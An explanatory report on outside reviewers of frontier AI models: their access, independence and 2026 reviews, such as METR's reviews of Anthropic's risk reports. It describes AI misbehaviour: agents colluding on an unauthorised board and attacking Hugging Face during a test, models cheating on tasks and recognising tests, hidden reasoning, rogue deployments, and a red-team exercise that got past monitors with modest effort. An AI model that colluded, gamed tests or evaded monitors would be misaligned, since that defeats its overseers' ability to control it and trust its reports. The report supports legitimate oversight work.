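# Independent outside reviewers of AI evaluations and release decisions: powers, access and conflicts of interest

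## Who are the outside reviewers of AI systems, and what do they review?

A few companies (developers) train the most capable AI models, and each largely decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. An outside reviewer is a non-governmental person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests a model or judges the developer's evidence about it. Much of that evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards can stop it. An audit is stricter because someone with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

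### From training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Before and during a training run, the developer has to decide whether to proceed, with little evidence except forecasts from earlier models and tests on unfinished versions. Once the model works, the developer can deploy it internally, which means its own staff and systems use it, often before any customer does. The release decision, on whether to offer the model to the public or to selected customers, comes last and is the most fully documented.

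The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, described the usual procedure in a report on third-party assessments. Internal teams first run a capability assessment to establish whether the model has crossed a threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Two kinds of document record the result for outsiders. A system card, which the developer publishes with the model, describes the tests and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose.

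OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a release decision can fall between full approval and refusal. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and released it to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day, 3 September. Six days later, it revised the card to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, which probe whether a model behaves as its makers intend, adding that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings.

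Much outside testing has focused on the period just before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, argued that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer halts training. Employees can misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines while still in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) took this as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing.

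METR called tests before release likely necessary but argued that developers and evaluators relied on them too heavily. In a progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) went further and said that, for risks from misaligned models, periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing one model at its public launch. But a developer can train and deploy a stronger model between two periodic reviews. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore proposed combining periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

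### Why anyone wants outside review

The developer knows far more about its model than the public does, and it earns money from releasing it. Outsiders can read the system card, but Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

Full publication would expose trade secrets, such as training methods, and help people defeat safeguards by showing in detail how they fail. Even METR, which wants developers to disclose more, accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. An expert can instead read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies already give this kind of access to financial auditors and potential acquirers, who see their books, and to penetration testers, whom they hire to attack their systems.

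With outside review, the public no longer has to trust the developer, but it does have to trust the reviewer's competence and freedom from pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among its many authors. All three organizations do this kind of work and would presumably do more of it under the paper's proposals, though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is less enthusiastic. It says third-party assessments can complement internal processes but cannot replace them, and that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, which leaves the developer to decide when to ask and how much to show.

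### Four different jobs

People sometimes use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities, as a speaker complained in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, published by the research group FAR.AI. It therefore helps to ask what a reviewer does.

Some reviewers receive a version of the model and test it with their own methods, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a robustness assessment. The tests may be open-ended, such as METR's tasks for measuring autonomous research ability, or adversarial, where testers try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Confidence in a conclusion rises when separate teams reach it by different methods. A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on the testers' skill, and even expert teams can miss a method of attack. The Forum separately lists a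 function it calls supplementation, in which a specialist, for instance in biosecurity, designs tests for the developer's internal use. This is closer to consultancy, and the Forum says it is less about evaluating the developer's safety claims.

Other reviewers check the developer's tests. They can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring rules, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They can also examine the design of the tests without running the model. For example, they might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or general knowledge of microbiology, or whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or puzzle-solving. METR did this kind of review in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for the gpt-oss models, together with OpenAI's response.

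A reviewer may also judge a whole risk argument, following the reasoning from test results to the claim that a model is safe enough. The Forum calls this holistic review and classes it, like the checking of tests, as confirmation. Typical faults in risk arguments are treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or citing the favourable data and dismissing the rest. In October and November 2026 METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Forum acknowledges that such reviews are inherently limited because they rely on documents, which describe how safeguards should work but don't show how they perform under stress.

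The fourth job is investigating incidents, which the Forum's scheme does not cover. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published their findings on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed no confidential material important to their conclusions before publication. METR's idea of a thorough investigation is much larger, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It would establish which models took part, whether they tried to deceive people, and which training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview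 staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. An embedded reviewer, who works on the developer's premises and systems for that long, is better placed to do this than a visitor.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has proposed a simpler division, between generating facts and analysing evidence. For example, testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack generates a fact, while reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models means analysing evidence that mostly came from Anthropic. Shlegeris suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. He thinks the two activities may require different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. He also finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* groups them together.

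He is probably right about staffing, since a good penetration tester is not necessarily a good judge of a long argument about risk. But an analyst who cannot commission tests has to trust the developer's facts, and the higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe are meant to reduce that reliance. Separate organisations could do the two jobs, as long as the analysts can ask the testers to check facts that look doubtful.

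### The reviewers

METR is the most prominent of the nonprofit reviewers. According to its *Evaluation reports*, it has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it accepts no compensation for its model evaluations. Redwood Research, Transluce and SecureBio are also nonprofits. Redwood studies how to keep control of models that might work against their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.

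Two of the reviewers are commercial. Goodfire is a start-up that works on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations. Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, sells AI services to businesses and governments.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Few experts still have both skill in drawing out a model's abilities and deep knowledge of a field such as biology. A year later, Axios reported that evaluators were under pressure from the pace of development and the rapidly rising cost of computing power.

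Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run many of the same tests but do not meet the definition of an outside reviewer because they belong to the state. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement. The network describes third-party evaluators as crucial. Brundage and colleagues want private reviewers partly so that the public does not have to depend entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed.

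### Standing, access and independence

Standing is a reviewer's recognised right to take part in a decision, which can range from a right to be heard to a power to block. The developer may disregard the reviewer's conclusion if the role is advisory, but not if it is binding. Access covers what the reviewer may see, run and ask. Independence is harder to define. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) looks at how much the developer controls which systems are examined, what questions reviewers may ask about them, and whether the findings become public. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway a reviewer's judgment. It can undermine independence even where the developer has no such control.

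A reviewer can have any two of standing, access and independence but lack the third. Suppose a developer wants a second opinion on whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. A consultant whose income depends on the developer's contracts sits on the release committee and reads every test log. She has standing and access, but not independence. If a university biologist with no ties to the company takes over her seat and vote but sees only the draft system card, the biologist lacks access. If the biologist instead tests the full model for a month and sends her results to a committee that has no duty to read them, she lacks standing.

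### The first tests and the complaint of 2024

The earliest outside tests of GPT-4 were similar to that last case, but with poorer access. In early 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's method. They examined whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, which they together called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The team thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the tested versions close to having these abilities without fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

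ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged both limits and wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the deployed model before anyone could reliably judge its emergent risks, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had run those tests.

ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR. In 2024, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, correcting many people's assumption that it now audited the big developers. It had piloted some informal procedures but did not yet have the formal arrangements with access commitments that it wanted.

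The same year, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* criticized the industry for this. It found only one recent case in public information of a developer giving an evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British government's institute, but the models had their safety training in place and the groups were not allowed to fine-tune them. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability under those restrictions, their results reveal little about what a determined attacker might manage.

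AI Lab Watch argued that the red teaming developers had promised the White House involved far less work than an evaluation team's tests. By its rough estimates, red teaming usually meant several specialists probing a model for about ten hours each, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that it has spent some 10,000 hours developing. But Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic itself. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post recalled someone at one of the companies saying that external evaluators were very slow, and that the company was far better at eliciting its own models' capabilities.

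METR's list of evaluations supports the complaint. It has entries for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, then none until GPT-4o in August 2024. Reports on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed that autumn, and the list marks all three reports as partnerships with the developer. Only the o1-preview report appeared on the day of its model's release, since OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May and Anthropic had launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

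## What have outside reviewers done so far, and what did they find?

In the summer of 2025, METR began asking developers about things it could not test itself. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5, it listed the assumptions behind its conclusions in an "assurance checklist" and asked OpenAI to confirm them. A low test score means little if, for instance, the developer knows a better way of running the model and has not told the testers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It found many cases of cheating but judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose.

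METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments, also in 2025, had a more visible effect. OpenAI planned to publish the models' weights, which would let anyone retrain them, and it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked for a review because few organisations outside the large developers could have run the experiments themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that, over several weeks, the company gave outside assessors records of test runs and details of its retraining method, and they recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to some recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. The assessors improved a test that informed the release, but OpenAI does not claim that they changed the release decision.

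### Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's own models would, without being asked, take harmful actions that later contributed to a catastrophe, such as poisoning a successor's training data or copying themselves out of the company. It put the risk from the models then in use at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks.

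The argument rested on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to 28 October. A small team read the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also supplied sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research about the tests Apollo had run on an early version of the model. METR did few checks of its own. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the systems meant to detect misbehaviour, on its own collection of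 examples, but the examples did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect.

The most useful discovery came from a checklist item about training pressure on the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR later attributed the problem to miscommunication inside the company.

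METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's written answers, so that it could compare those answers with what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers.

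Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models whose behaviour was well known. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation needed to reach a given performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. METR could not directly verify the figures. It did verify that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version, and it thought the redactions were reasonable because most of the missing details would have helped competitors.

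METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which a model might do without writing it down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised the alignment tests as tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had since corrected its report. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

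When METR announced the review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many claims, and that its current review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. The training pressure episode supports this. METR's question exposed an error because Anthropic was willing to look again. A company that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated its first answer, and a single interview would probably not have contradicted it.

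### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and both sides had finished revising by early March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

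METR was less sure about some of the steps. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment assessment, and METR marked its own position as "uncertain". METR expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour, mostly minor, that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task the models could handle, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

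One of Anthropic's experiments measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the published result was worryingly high. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true ability was probably lower. METR therefore worried slightly less about that result, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

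Anthropic revised the report, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original, so that readers could see what Anthropic had first written. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and did not use it, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between models. METR says it wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not veto it.

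In its summary of the review, METR (2026) said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible reasoning, but a reviewer who has to report before a release will not have such evidence. The review is therefore a poor guide to how confident METR could have been when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

METR relied even more on hindsight in its review of another Anthropic document, the general risk report of February 2026. In the section METR examined, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an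 entry-level researcher.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was nearly zero would have ticked the same box. Anthropic told employees on the form that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people nevertheless gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

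One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic disclosed this in correspondence, and METR (2026) listed it as a significant issue because the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had missed the mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers. The mistake came to light in the next review, when METR looked at the survey in more detail, though it still received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

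METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was low, and that it would likely have disagreed with the company based on the report alone. It accepted the company's conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence about the survey. Neither review led to any reported change in how the company deployed Opus 4.6. METR published the second review on 8 May, two months after starting it. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

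METR did not review the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in those fields. Specialists such as SecureBio can supply some of that expertise. OpenAI lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations that supplemented its own tests of GPT-5. But a virology test score is only one piece of evidence, and someone still has to judge the developer's whole argument that the biological risk is acceptable.

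### The August 2026 report and the pace of research

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. METR reviewed its section on misalignment on 20 October and its section on automated research on 5 November. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's position in late October as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low, much as in the spring. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of these reports. It had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

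Meanwhile, from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff did a much deeper study inside Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a German translation of METR's account in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they had access to internal data on training runs, computing power and test results, as well as forecasts for future models, and interviewed the employees responsible.

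Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research probably explained much of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. The Next Web reports that Anthropic estimated in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. METR's is more alarming, particularly because METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months.

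Outsiders cannot check how METR reached this view because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them, but it admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Even after eleven weeks with better access than any earlier review had, METR was not fully confident. According to uncutnews.ch, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

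### One assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question and built the argument itself, whereas the reviews of Anthropic's documents began from arguments Anthropic had written. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered the companies' internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, rather than a particular launch.

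Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report and released it on 19 May. The companies had no right to approve the text, but they received a draft a week before publication. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

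METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. This finding is more uncomfortable than anything in the reviews of Anthropic's reports, and METR would have had more trouble publishing it under an agreement that gave each company a veto.

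The companies still had considerable influence. Each could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the report declined, was never asked, or joined and then withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

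METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is often good editing, but a reviewer with no relationship to protect might have made different choices, and readers cannot see the claims that METR dropped.

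A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the systems that monitor such agents. In its mid-2026 progress report, METR said that the researcher succeeded with modest effort but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because a model has to plan where monitors may see it. In October, METR's *Updates* reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises gave the developers specific faults to fix, which is more than most document reviews can offer.

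### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was the first of these reviews to start from known harm. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to learn how their test was scored than to steal the answers.

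The three investigators had little time to establish this. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The total of six days was still far less than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. There was far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

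This weakens findings about what the agents were trying to achieve more than it weakens message counts, which are fairly easy to confirm by other means. Judging the agents' aims requires interpretation, and a summary that leaves out a few revealing messages could change the answer. Greenblatt also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, so more days on site would have solved only part of the problem.

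OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by four outside groups, but Mother Jones reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

### Tests before release

METR also still tests individual models, and it now reports sooner than it did in 2024. It published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched that model. METR lists both evaluations as partnerships with the developer.

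The difficulty now lies in the tests themselves. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. A month later, METR said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Low time horizons are the most useful for release decisions, because a model that fails at long tasks is unlikely to manage elaborate sabotage. METR can no longer offer that reassurance once a model's time horizon exceeds what the tasks can measure, and building longer tasks is slow because skilled people have to attempt them first.

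Anthropic had the same problem when its autonomy tests could no longer set an upper limit on Opus 4.6's capabilities, and it turned to a survey instead. In March, METR thought it was still feasible to build tests that set such a limit for current models, and it recommended that Anthropic develop them. METR's review of the survey two months later suggests that the survey was a poor substitute.

### Time, people and concealment

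METR, a nonprofit, did most of this work. It reviewed Anthropic's reports, led the assessment of four companies, supplied two of the three Hugging Face investigators and tested new models in between. Some of the projects overlapped. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in the same weeks as it led the assessment of the four companies. Familiarity with a developer helps, because METR could reuse what Anthropic had told it in earlier reviews. But because METR does so much of the work, a blind spot there could affect nearly everything the public knows from outside review, and few other organisations are in a position to notice it.

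A short review can still find bad reasoning. Using only the questionnaire and some correspondence, METR showed that Anthropic had relied too heavily on its survey. Checking facts takes longer, because someone has to read the logs, rerun the experiment or question employees separately. METR did little of this in its reviews of Anthropic's documents.

Even an honest developer may pass on falsely reassuring results, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. METR recommended measuring how often models notice that they are being tested and how this changes their behaviour. It also suggested that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never use them to guide training, so that a model could not learn to pass them without becoming safer.

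The reviewers have hardly been tested against a dishonest developer. None of these reviews reports catching a company in a deliberate deception. METR found the errors about the training pressure, the faulty experiment and the missing survey answer through Anthropic's own replies. That reflects well on Anthropic, but it also means that METR's methods worked only with help from the company it was checking.

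In the assurance checklist, METR asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read what the company had told the reviewers. This was an inexpensive safeguard against false answers, because any employee who knew an answer was false could object. It depends on employees reading the document and feeling safe enough to speak up. People outside the company could not check the answers in the same way, because METR could not publish them.

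## What terms did Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded reviewers in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies let outside reviewers work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match that commitment. Altman said that reviewers would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced terms for one reviewer, METR, that come close to employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four reviewers in November, but these reviewers can see and ask much less than an employee can.

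The promises also covered publication. Amodei said that reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reports. OpenAI set two conditions, saying that companies and reviewers should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. An agreed scope may prevent a reviewer who finds something odd in one team's test results from asking another team about it, which an employee could usually do.

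Neither company had yet settled its terms for embedded reviewers. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded reviewer but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The White House Accord, which both companies signed at the end of the month, lists independent evaluation as a safety measure but does not specify how to conduct it. In a public letter, reviewers asked for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

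A shared list of conditions helps reviewers who would otherwise negotiate alone, but the companies still choose who gets access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that reviewers know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

### The negotiations

Reuters learned about the talks from people who did not want to be named. Two of them said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what reviewers could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some reviewers.

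The companies feared that reviewers' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring reviewers from working at two companies at once. Both measures would make leaks less likely but the reviews worse. Few employees will speak frankly about their employer in front of a company observer. The ban would also have prevented METR from assessing four companies at once in early 2026, unless it applied only to individual staff members.

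Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that reviewers it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new reviewers while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that reviewers could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

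That summer, however, OpenAI had agreed stricter terms with METR and Redwood Research for their test of its agent monitors, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader of the summary cannot tell whether anything is missing. The two organisations said that some earlier evaluations had been more open and that they expected future ones to be as well.

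Reuters saw a contract under which a reviewer could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but in AI the same fact can be both a trade secret and essential to judging a risk. For example, a competitor might want to copy a developer's method for training a model to write out its reasoning if it worked, while a reviewer would need to know whether the method taught the model to hide bad intentions.

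On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish assessments promptly, and be open about access limits and redactions. The same month it proposed an alignment assessment that would look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones reports that METR ideally wanted reviewers to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions.

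### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have office space, company laptops, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR.

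Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the network's design), but accounts differ on what the exclusion means. Reuters reports that METR cannot access any of this material. An earlier, shorter version of the Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes the same categories as grounds for redacting what METR publishes.

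The difference matters particularly for architecture, because some designs could let a model do much of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which monitors that read the chain of thought would miss. If METR can read about the design but not publish it, METR can still take it into account and warn readers that something is missing. Without that access, METR may not realise that its conclusions depend on the design.

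METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Reviewers in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights to the second and access close to an employee's.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the chapter's predecessor. This fills a gap left by METR's reviews. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic has not named anyone in the second tier. It is at an early stage of work with Faculty, which would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks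 on whether models behave as intended, and is also in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic expects reviewers to be competent and independent of the company. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that independence means, for example, not owning Anthropic's shares or receiving funding from it.

METR's terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise, but SecureBio's do not, because they let Anthropic approve the report, which is editorial control. Anthropic's reason for keeping that right is that new reviewers have yet to learn how its models work. A newcomer could misread a test log and publish a damaging mistake, but Anthropic could catch such mistakes by commenting on a draft, and it could redact dangerous biological details. The right of approval also lets it hold back a correct finding.

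### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while reviewers were negotiating with the company. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

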